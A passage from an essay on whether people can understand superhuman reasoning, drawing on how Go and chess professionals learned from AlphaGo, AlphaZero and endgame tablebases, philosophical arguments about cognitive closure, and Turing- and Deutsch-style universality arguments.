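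The magic square helps by reducing what a player has to relate. She can see whether three numbers are in a line instead of adding them. This works only because the eight winning sets happen to match the eight lines of the square. If the target is 14 instead of 15, there are still eight winning sets, one of which is 1, 4 and 9. But the centre of a square is on four lines, and no number is in more than three of the new winning sets, so no arrangement of the nine numbers turns this game into noughts and crosses.

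A player who learned only to use the square has no other method when it stops working, but one who knows why it worked can at least see why it no longer does. She could draw nine dots and connect each winning set with a curve. The drawing would contain all the information, but she would have to trace the curves one by one to find out who was winning.

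## What chess and Go players have learned from superhuman play

Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Professionals have studied such programs ever since. They keep records of their games, so researchers can measure how much they have improved.

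### Go before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It scored each move using KataGo, another superhuman program, which estimates a player's chance of winning. If KataGo's best move gives a player a 55% chance and her own move gives her 52%, she has lost 3 percentage points, so her move scores 97 out of 100.

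The average score hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. A typical move scored about 0.6 points higher than before, after adjusting for who was playing and how far the game had gone. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, so gains of that size add up to about 18 points per player.

Players also became more original. Every game eventually departs from all earlier recorded games, and this happened sooner after 2016. The first new move in a game used to score about 0.6 points worse than other moves. After superhuman programs arrived, the difference was less than 0.1, so professionals could try something new without playing much worse.

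Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had made these gains by memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50. Players gave better replies when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped. The rise in originality also remained when the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the records, as if programs had played them before 2016.

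These tests make it unlikely that memorising explains the whole improvement, but they don't show that the players understand why their new moves are good. For example, Go programs often invade a corner very early in the game, which most professionals used to consider a mistake. A player can copy this habit and use it successfully in positions she has never seen, which is one part of understanding it, and still be unable to say why it works.

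The study also had no comparison group, because all professionals could learn from the programs at about the same time. In a separate study of Go professionals, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that younger players improved more than older ones. If younger players used the programs more, this fits the explanation that players learned from them.

### Concepts from inside AlphaZero

Go players learned mainly from the moves that programs chose and the winning chances they estimated. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside DeepMind's AlphaZero for chess concepts that the program used and that people did not use but could learn. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could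 detect many human chess concepts in its neural network.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into lists of up to 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, given by a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Suppose a list had only three numbers. A position that AlphaZero plays toward gives (2, 5, 1), and one that it avoids gives (2, 3, 4). With the weights (0, 1, 0), the first position scores 5 and the second scores 3, so the second number in the list may be related to AlphaZero's choice.

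When AlphaZero looks ahead, it compares many possible lines of play. The researchers searched for weights that favoured the line it chose over the lines it rejected, at every step. If v is the set of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the lists for a chosen and a rejected line after t moves, the condition is

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

They reversed the inequality for plans meant to avoid something. They then looked for the weights that met the condition with the smallest sum of absolute values. This sets most weights to zero and removes irrelevant detail.

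Many of the resulting concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on some positions that illustrated the concept and testing it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if patterns in positions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns in positions from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

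Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts, and nobody told them what the concepts were. They first tried a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
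|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25% to 47%.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems pointless until a few moves later, when White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn move has left Black's king more exposed. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost. A player who sees that the plan depends on the pawn move also knows when the plan would fail.

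The experiment is weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Each concept had only about four puzzles before study and four after, so one unusually easy or hard puzzle could change the result. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant, but they describe the study as a proof of concept.

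The grandmasters may also have learned a more general habit, such as looking for moves that seem unnatural. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that players at this level already look for surprising moves. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

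Even if the gains are real, they don't show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero learned, because the researchers had discarded nearly all the concepts before the test. The researchers also found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. A grandmaster could therefore understand the plan in one position and find a similar plan in another without anyone being able to state the general idea.

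### Perfect play without reasons

Chess players have another source of superhuman moves, the *endgame tablebase*, which lists the correct result for every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate, marking every position in which a player is checkmated as lost for that player. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until it can mark nothing more, and the remaining positions are draws. It also counts the rounds to find how many moves each win takes.

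As Sadmine (2023) notes, tablebases now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, while chess as a whole remains unsolved. Superhuman programs still make mistakes, and a tablebase can reveal them in these endings because it is always right.

Some of the wins take hundreds of moves. In the 1990s Lewis Stiller found a position with a rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to win a piece or force checkmate. The longest known win with seven pieces takes nearly 550 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would be no better at Stiller's endings than a beginner. He compared seeing the moves to "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but you don't understand one word".

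People can learn some endings from a tablebase. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson bet the American grandmaster Walter Browne that he couldn't win with a queen against a rook when a database was defending. Browne had 50 moves, and a perfect player would have needed 31 from the starting position. He failed, partly because the database often moved the rook far from its king, which textbooks advised against. After studying the ending for a couple of weeks, he tried again from another position and won the rook on his fiftieth move.

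An ending with two bishops against a knight proved much harder to learn. Since 1851, chess books had said that the defender could draw by reaching a certain arrangement of pieces. In 1983 Thompson's calculations showed that the bishops usually win, though it can take 66 moves to capture the knight. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted to know whether an expert could master this ending by learning from the database. John Roycroft, who had founded a magazine about chess endings, agreed to try. He studied the ending for months and improved, but never learned to win it reliably against the database.

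### What makes a way of winning teachable

The length of the ending alone can't explain why Roycroft failed. Checkmating a lone king with a bishop and knight can take 33 moves, and many club players have learned to do it. They first drive the king to the edge of the board, then along the edge to a corner that the bishop can attack. At each stage they know their goal and can see whether they are getting closer. Browne had similar stages to aim for with his queen. During much of the ending with two bishops, a person sees no obvious progress, and the database shows only that the win is one move closer.

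Players can also learn a plan more easily if it depends on a few features of the position. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice depends on one pawn, so they can look for the same weakness in other games. In the longest endings, moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a draw, and players may find no rule for which squares matter. There may be a rule that nobody has found, or the results may have no description much shorter than the endgame table.

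Part of the difference comes from how the two systems work. AlphaZero has to choose moves in new positions, so its network must use features that many positions share. A tablebase stores a separate answer for each position, so it doesn't need shared features. Shared features don't guarantee that people can learn from a network, as the number of concepts that failed the first filter suggests.

A pattern can be useful even if people can't state it exactly. Michie (1982) described patterns in rook-against-knight endings that masters recognised easily but programmers found effectively impossible to write down as rules. A program called ID3 built rules from examples instead. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment also learned the concepts from examples, without written explanations.

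Tablebases may also make endings look harder to understand than they are, because they usually give the fastest win. A person only needs some way to win, and a slower one may follow a simpler plan. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books that turned the results of endgame databases into advice for players. He had to choose among the winning moves and work out what they had in common, which the databases did not do. Roycroft's failure shows only that one expert could not master one ending with the help he had, and a better teacher might have helped him.

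### How far the lesson carries

Players have learned from the programs but have not caught up with them. The best players still lose to the programs, and the four grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

Games are also unusually easy to learn from. Professionals play thousands of them under the same rules, so they can try a new idea repeatedly and see whether it helps them win. Mathematicians get less practice with a construction that appears in only one proof, and they have no final score to check their understanding against. But a player can win with an idea she doesn't understand, so better results in chess or Go don't necessarily show better understanding.

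Schut and colleagues could teach grandmasters with positions and moves alone because the grandmasters already knew the pieces. The researchers note that people in other fields might need new language before they could learn from a machine. A new proof may depend on objects that nobody has defined before, and a reader has to understand those definitions before she can follow the first step.

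## Arguments that some ideas are closed to the human mind

Some philosophers believe that people cannot form certain concepts, even with the help of examples and simpler ideas. The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this limit, called cognitive closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, although electrons are real.

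Someone closed to an idea would fail to grasp it even with all the data and endless time. Closure is therefore different from ordinary ignorance, a lack of data, or a lack of time. Biologists once did not know how parents pass traits to their offspring, but they had no trouble understanding the answer when they found it in DNA. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, and that a cleverer species in our position couldn't either. Lack of time would stop any one person from reading the 17 million lines of Alpöge's Lean files.

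McGinn calls a problem *relatively* closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others can't. Arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos but not to humans. A problem is *absolutely* closed if no possible mind can solve it. If an AI system understood something that people never could, that would be a case of relative closure.

### The argument from biology

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that every mind has some built-in structure, since things without any, such as bricks, never learn anything. He concluded that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows:

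1. The human mind has a built-in structure.
2. Any built-in structure limits the thoughts a mind can have.
3. A mind with limits on its thoughts cannot grasp some important truths about the world.
4. The human mind therefore cannot grasp some important truths about the world.

The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly believes that people have an innate capacity for science with its own scope and limits. He divides open questions into *problems*, which this capacity can solve, and *mysteries*, which it cannot. He draws a parallel with language, where the innate structure that lets children learn a human language easily also prevents them from learning other possible languages in the same way.

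Almost everyone accepts that the mind has a structure, but that structure may not limit what it can think. A computer with a fixed design can run any program if it has enough memory, and the physicist David Deutsch thinks the same is true of people. Even if there are thoughts we can't have, we might still be able to think about the same things in other ways. Vlerick imagines two creatures that describe the position of a point. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other divides the area into squares, picks the one containing the point, divides it into smaller squares, and so on. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can locate the point just as precisely.

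This shows that having limits doesn't imply closure, though Vlerick accepts that closure may still exist. His example also makes access look easier than it sometimes is. Roman and positional numerals can represent the same numbers, but multiplying with Roman ones is much harder. Similarly, people might be able to represent a truth only in a form that doesn't help them understand it.

Fodor also expected limits because he thought that people are born with all their basic concepts and can make new ones only by combining these. Vlerick objects that it is hard to believe Aristotle was born with the building blocks of "proton". People can also use instruments or other people to detect things for which they have no concept of their own. Vlerick borrows an example from Matthew Rellihan, in which a colour-blind man picks out red objects by asking his wife. He can do this correctly for the rest of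 his life without knowing what red looks like.

The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection is economical, so our ancestors' brains were not selected for the power to understand the whole universe. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) discusses this argument. But their brains were not selected for the power to discover evolution either, and people discovered it anyway. McGinn, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, calls closure "a biological law" but finds the explanations offered for it unimpressive.

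### Animals and permanent nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued by analogy with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. His argument is roughly this:

1. People with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand general relativity.
2. If everyone were like them, general relativity would still be true, though nobody could understand it.
3. There could be higher beings who are to us as we are to the nine-year-olds, and who understand truths that we never could.
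4. Those truths would hold whether or not the higher beings existed.
5. There may therefore be truths that no human could ever understand.

McGinn and others make the same comparison with animals. In The Conversation, Boudry recalls Daniel Dennett's objection that other animals can't even understand the questions. A dog will never wonder whether there is a largest prime number, let alone find out. People can ask questions, discuss them and improve them, so it is risky to infer our limits from those of creatures that can't.

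In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016), Erhan Demircioğlu answers that some limits on what animals can understand have nothing to do with language. Dennett accepted that a chimpanzee may easily grasp things that a dog cannot. Neither animal can put a question into words, so the difference between them must have another cause, and people might have limits of that kind too. Demircioğlu claims only that the analogy with animals makes it plausible that some ideas are closed to humans. He compares the analogy to Thomas Reid's suggestion that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways.

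A mind might also understand a question without being able to understand the answer. McGinn imagines a mind that can form only concepts copied from what it perceives. It could notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated, and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules. In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn suggests that there may also be questions people can't ask because they lack the right concepts.

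Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better comparison than dogs because they could ask why things fall. But Nagel doesn't establish what stops them from understanding the answer. Halford and colleagues suggested that children find proportions hard because they have to relate four quantities at once. If the nine-year-olds had the same kind of difficulty with general relativity, they would be short of working memory rather than closed to the idea, and better notation, or concepts that combine several variables into one, might help them.

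### Do questions come with their answers?

Dennett offered a further reason for optimism, which Demircioğlu quotes. Of all possible books with under 500 pages of short English sentences, one must explain consciousness best. Dennett argued that if we can understand every short English sentence, surely we can understand that book. But even the best such book might explain consciousness poorly, since Dennett hasn't shown that short English sentences can express the solution. We might also understand every sentence in the book without understanding the explanation, just as a person can follow every line of a proof without understanding why it works.

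Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that understanding a question always involves understanding its possible answers. If he is right, people can't formulate a problem whose solution they could never formulate. This works for yes-or-no questions, since anyone who understands the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, understands what it would be for it to be true or false. It works less well for questions that begin with "why". In 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no cube is the sum of two cubes, and that the same holds for all higher powers. His readers could understand the claim and ask why it was true, but Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s used modular forms, a concept nobody in 1637 had. Kriegel could reply that Fermat's readers were capable of learning about modular forms. That is probably true, but it doesn't follow from their understanding the question. Demircioğlu (2017), in *Human cognitive closure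 and mysterianism*, also rejects Kriegel's argument. Kriegel himself wrote that a mind produced by evolution can hardly be immune to every kind of ignorance in principle.

### Truths that nobody could translate

Donald Davidson's objection, in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), is more general. Suppose Martians think so differently from us that we could never translate what they say. Claiming that they know truths closed to us means supposing that many of their sentences are true. Davidson, following the logician Alfred Tarski, explains truth with examples such as this: the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of the example translates the German, so we could not complete such an example for a sentence we could never translate. Davidson concluded that we can't make sense of a language that is largely true and untranslatable.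 We would not even have good reason to think that the Martians' noises were a language.

Nagel replied that people can say that a truth may exist without being able to state it. They can say "some truths are beyond us" using only general ideas, such as *some* and *true*. The nine-year-olds could say it too, and they would be right, although none of them could state general relativity.

Nagel's reply successfully defends the possibility that some ideas are closed to the human mind. Davidson's argument is still a problem for anyone who claims to have found such an idea, because they need evidence that an untranslatable thought is about anything. Suppose researchers found one of the nameless distinctions that Pierucci and colleagues think a language model may use. If the model made correct predictions with the distinction and failed without it, that would be some evidence that the distinction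 corresponds to something real, even before anyone could say what.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn thinks he has found an actual case. People know that the brain produces consciousness, but nobody has explained how a collection of cells can have experiences. His argument has these steps:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People could form a concept of this property only through introspection, by perceiving the brain, or by inference from what they perceive there.
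3. Introspection shows people their conscious states, but not how those states depend on the brain.
4. The senses show things arranged in space, and no spatial property of the brain could explain consciousness.
5. When people infer hidden causes from what they observe in the brain, they introduce only what they need to explain physical events. They don't need consciousness for this, or the property that explains it.
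6. People therefore can't form a concept of the property.

McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness may be quite simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution. He also thinks greater general intelligence wouldn't help our descendants find the explanation if they kept forming concepts in the same ways we do.

McGinn considers introspection and observation separately, but scientists can combine them by asking people what they are experiencing while recording their brain activity. The facts to be explained then include the experiences. McGinn could answer that this gives us only a list of which brain states go with which experiences. His case would then depend on the claim that nothing spatial could ever explain consciousness. His main support for that claim is that he cannot imagine such an explanation and expects that his readers can't either. Many people once found it just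 as hard to imagine how chemistry could produce a living thing.

McGinn also argues that a complete theory of consciousness is closed to us because we can't know what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. The theory would explain how the bat's brain produces that experience, and in his view we couldn't understand the explanation without knowing what the experience is like. At most, this argument rules out our understanding a theory that covers every kind of mind, and people might still explain their own.

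Another dispute is whether McGinn can consistently say that a natural explanation exists. Demircioğlu has argued that McGinn's reasons for closure contradict this claim, while Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, finds no contradiction.

### Stating an answer and making sense of it

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a computer announces that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, and nobody knows what this means. Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn confuses this sort of situation with having no answer at all. They call a problem *representationally* closed if people could never produce the true theory, and *psychologically* closed if the true theory could never make intuitive sense to them. This gives four possibilities:

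| Can people produce the true theory? | What makes sense to them? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The Earth moves round the Sun |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Perhaps quantum mechanics |
| No | A false theory | The soul as an explanation of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | The true theory would not, even if they were given it | Consciousness, as Vlerick and Boudry read McGinn |

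According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn shows at most that people find the relation between mind and brain baffling, which doesn't mean that science can't produce the correct theory. This is a fair criticism of his appeal to what people can imagine, but his 1989 argument is also about how people form concepts. In that paper, he believed that people couldn't reach the explanation themselves, but he said explicitly that they would understand it and stop being puzzled if God handed it to them "on a plate".

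"Understanding" covers several abilities here. Boudry and colleagues later replaced "psychological" with "imaginative", and gave the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but people can work out how many edges it has. Moving a point makes a line, moving a line sideways makes a square, moving a square makes a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The cube has 12 edges where it starts and 12 where it stops, and each of its 8 corners traces out another, so the tesseract has 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. The same method gives 32 + 32 + 16 = 80 for the five-dimensional version. Someone can understand this result without picturing the shape, as with the formula for distance in five dimensions.

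A person could also have a correct theory and understand much less than this. If an AI system gave her a formula that always made the right predictions, she could state it and apply it without being able to explain it or adapt it to a new problem. With superhuman reasoning, this possibility is more worrying than the lack of a picture alone. *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure*, a Turkish paper that replies to Vlerick and Boudry, holds that people have access to an answer only if they grasp it inwardly. This requirement seems too strict if grasping an answer inwardly means having a picture or a feeling, but reasonable if it means being able to explain the answer.

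Boudry and colleagues argue that McGinn and his allies also consider only the unaided brain. With instruments, mathematics, computers and other people, we have understood a great deal that we couldn't have understood with our brains alone. They imagine aliens who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never conceive of curved space. The aliens would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to be like a swamp, where progress gradually slows, rather than a wall. In their view, anyone who claims that a problem is closed should have to show that no possible combination of aids would help.

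Nobody could show that an idea would stay closed to people whatever aids they had, because nobody knows what aids people will invent. Those who think people can understand anything can't show that suitable aids exist for every problem, either. The history of science is also a biased sample, since it records only the concepts that people managed to form. Any concepts they could never form would be missing, so the record would look just as encouraging whether or not such concepts exist.

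### Quantum mechanics as a test

The predictions of quantum mechanics are extremely accurate, but the physicist Richard Feynman said, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." A simple experiment shows what he found strange. A photon, a particle of light, meets a half-silvered mirror, from which it can take either of two paths. The paths meet at a second half-silvered mirror with detectors A and B behind it. If something blocks one path, a quarter of the photons reach A, a quarter reach B, and the obstacle absorbs the rest. With both paths open, all the photons reach A, so opening the second path stops photons from reaching B.

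To predict this, physicists give each route to a detector an *amplitude*, a number that can be negative. (More generally, it is a complex number.) They add up the amplitudes of all the routes to a detector and square the total to get the probability that the photon arrives there. For the two detectors, this gives

A: (½ + ½)² = 1

B: (½ − ½)² = 0.

With one path blocked, each detector has only one route left, and the probability is (½)² = ¼.

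A student who has learned this can say why no photons reach B. She can also predict that adding a piece of glass that reverses the sign on one path will send them all to B, and she can use the same rule in other experiments. But she can't say what the photon is doing between the mirrors. Physicists have proposed several answers. In one, a wave guides the photon along a single path. In another, both paths occur and belong to a reality with many branches. People can learn both accounts, and physicists disagree partly from a lack of evidence rather than a lack of concepts, since no experiment so far has decided between them.

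Quantum mechanics also becomes less strange with practice. Boudry and colleagues note that experienced physicists can often tell that a result is wrong before they do the full calculation. Even the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, is mostly a fact about ordinary waves. A short pulse of any wave is a mixture of many wavelengths. If Δx is the spread of the pulse in space and Δk the spread in its wavenumber (2π divided by the wavelength), then

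ΔxΔk ≥ ½.

In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum is p = ħk, where k is its wavenumber and ħ is a constant. Multiplying both sides of ΔxΔk ≥ 1/2 by ħ therefore gives the uncertainty principle, ΔxΔp ≥ ħ/2.

This history is awkward for McGinn's argument. He thought that people arrive at concepts such as "molecule" by imagining smaller versions of things they can see. Physicists did start from familiar waves, but the wave that describes several particles together doesn't exist in ordinary three-dimensional space, and they arrived at it through mathematics. McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on either perception or introspection, so people may have more ways of reaching a new concept than his argument allows.

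### Would a superior mind make closure testable?

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, doubts that mathematics frees us from our cognitive limits. His "What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?" (2022) points out that all human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. Perhaps reality works this way, or perhaps people have noticed only the parts of reality that they can describe this way. The AI-written proofs so far don't help decide between these possibilities, because they are also finite strings of symbols, which are all that the proof checker Lean can check.

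In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways an intelligence could surpass ours. It could do what people do but much faster, it could combine a large number of lesser minds, or it could think better, which Bostrom calls superiority in *quality*. If people are superior in quality to chimpanzees, a chimpanzee with unlimited time couldn't learn algebra, and neither could a million chimpanzees working together. A machine with the same advantage over people might have ideas beyond both the idealised person with unlimited time and the human community over generations. Bostrom's category describes such a machine but isn't evidence that anyone could build one.

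Philosophers have never been able to test closure directly, because nobody had an answer that people seemed unable to understand. If an AI system had such an answer, it could try to teach it to people, and researchers could test whether they understood. If even one person passed, that would prove the answer was not closed to humans.

A failed attempt to teach people an AI system's idea would prove much less than a successful one. The explanation may have been poor, or the learners may have needed ten more years of training. There may be no short explanation. The AI system may have found the correct answer without understanding it, and so have no explanation to give. An idea is closed to the human mind only if no explanation would ever work, and no finite number of failures can establish that.

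Some failures would still be stronger evidence of closure than others. Researchers could first check that another machine can learn the idea, as they did with AlphaZero's concepts. Suppose many AI systems of different designs learned an idea from the same lessons, while well-trained people kept failing at the same step, even with better teachers and more time. Suppose also that these people could use the idea only if a machine labelled every example for them, just as the colour-blind man relied on his wife. Closure would then be a serious explanation, though it would be wrong if a new notation later let people understand the idea.

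The test also requires a way to check that the AI system's answer is correct. Proof assistants provide one in mathematics, but a theory of consciousness would be much harder to check. Scientists could test whether the theory predicted what people report about their experiences, but a rival theory might predict the same reports, and animals such as bats can't report their experiences.

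## The argument that a person with paper and time can understand anything

If people can understand whatever any mind can understand, then no idea is closed to them, and tests for closure have nothing to find. The case for this claim, known as universality, comes from the theory of computation:

1. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out any computation.
2. Any mind's reasoning is a computation.
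3. A person can therefore carry out any other mind's reasoning.
4. Someone who can carry out a piece of reasoning can understand whatever another mind understands by means of it.
5. Nothing that another mind understands is therefore closed to people.

The step from carrying out reasoning to understanding it is easy to overlook, and most of the trouble lies there.

### A clerk with squared paper

When Alan Turing published "On Computable Numbers" in 1936, a computer was a person who did calculations. In Turing's analysis, this person writes symbols on squared paper, sees only a few squares at a time, and is in one of a limited number of states of mind. What she sees and her state of mind determine what she writes, where she looks next and which state of mind she enters. She can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, but she can compare them digit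 by digit.

Turing argued that a simple machine with a tape and a list of rules can compute anything that a person can compute by following rules. He designed a universal machine that, as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* records, can compute whatever any other such machine can. A person with a pencil can imitate this machine by reading a symbol, looking up a rule, writing a symbol and moving to a neighbouring square. With unlimited paper and time, she could run any computer program this way, including an AI model.

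The claim that all reasoning is computation is more controversial. The physicist Roger Penrose denies it because he thinks mathematicians can see that a set of formal rules is consistent when no machine following those rules could prove it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds this unconvincing in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), and notes that mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. The dispute matters little for superhuman reasoning by AI systems, because that reasoning is computation by construction, and if Penrose were right, people would have an ability that machines lack.

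Turing's analysis covers only mechanical methods. Calculemus' *CT thesis* says that such a method must require no insight or ingenuity from the person who carries it out. Turing imagined a clerk who stops after each step and leaves a note explaining how to go on. In a passage reproduced in Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013), he says that the note and the symbols on the tape completely determine the state of progress. A different person could therefore take over at every step, and the last one could write down the answer without anyone having followed the whole calculation.

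### 3,300 years for one word

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Mistral Large 4 contains about 1.05 trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters, but uses only some of them for each token. The French company Mistral (2026), which built it, puts the number of active parameters at 52 billion. The model multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes roughly two operations per parameter:

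2 × 52 billion = 104 billion operations per token

104 billion seconds ≈ 3,300 years

A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 3,300 years to produce one token and 3.3 million years to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens. This pace is generous, because the multiplications involve several digits. Gerke reported in *Large 4* that the preview version had 49 billion active parameters, so one token from it would take about 3,100 years.

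A million people who divided the work perfectly could produce a token in about 29 hours and the whole answer in a little over three years. A community could therefore carry out some of an AI system's reasoning by hand. But each person would see only calculations such as 0.0173 × −2.41, and nobody could tell from these what the answer was about.

If a person did a model's arithmetic on paper and the answer was a clear explanation in English, they could read it and perhaps understand it. But they would have learned just as much if a computer had run the model in a few seconds.

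### The man in the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines running a program without understanding what it is about. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which to him are "meaningless squiggles", and rules in English for matching one batch with another. The writing includes a story and questions about it. By following the rules, he answers the questions as well as a Chinese speaker would, without understanding any of the Chinese.

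Searle wanted to show that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program. One well-known objection is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system does understand the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls this the systems reply. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

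The universality argument has a problem whether Searle or the systems reply is right, because both accept that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand the story. Even if something in his head understood it after he memorised the rules, he couldn't tell a friend in English what it was about. Similarly, a person could carry out every step of an AI system's reasoning about a theorem without understanding why the theorem is true.

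### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch has a better version of the argument, based on creating explanations rather than following rules. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people can explain anything that can be explained. He was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes passages in which Deutsch considers two things Rees might mean. If our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply more of both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If our brains lack something else that no machine could supply, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which he considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

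In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that special brain hardware makes no difference to what people can understand. Suppose aliens have a part of the brain that lets them form concepts humans can't. That part receives signals and sends out others, so an artificial device could compute the same signals. A person with the device connected to her brain would have the missing ability. Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind, although installing one would require intricate changes to its neurons.

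The example of the ape weakens his case. Nobody would normally say that an ape can understand quantum theory because someone could rewire its brain to contain a physicist. If a person needed such large changes before she could follow an AI system's proof, we could say at most that somebody made out of her could follow it. One commenter in the online discussion accepts that he might come to understand anything with enough additions to his brain, but doubts that his future self could explain it to his present self.

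Deutsch thinks people rarely need new hardware, because they can learn. They guess at explanations, criticise them and make better guesses. In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), another interview, he insists that this is different from running a predetermined program. This distinction gives him an answer to the Chinese room. The man in the room only follows the rules, but an explainer in his place would compare the symbols, guess what some of them mean and test her guesses on the next story. With enough time and clues, she might learn to read Chinese.

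Deutsch's argument about the supernatural is less convincing. McGinn's armadillos can't grasp arithmetic, yet neither arithmetic nor the people who understand it are supernatural. Deutsch would answer that armadillos can't create explanations at all, whereas people made a jump to creating them without limit. This rules out closure only if no other kind of mind could make a further jump. He argues that the human way of creating knowledge is the most powerful there is, but in *The Beginning of Infinity* he also writes that we have "little explanation" of the abilities that came with the jump. Without an explanation, it is hard to be sure that those abilities have no limits. He also doesn't claim that people will explain everything, and he told Naval that we might miss a solution that was right under our noses.

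### Small steps and their price

Deutsch is right that people can get round some limits of their brains with pencil and paper. In theory, someone who can relate only three or four variables in one mental step can still compute a result that depends on hundreds. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carol vote on a motion, which passes if at least two of them vote yes. A clerk can find the result by answering five questions, each of which depends on only two things:

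1. Did Ben or Carol vote yes?
2. Did both Ben and Carol vote yes?
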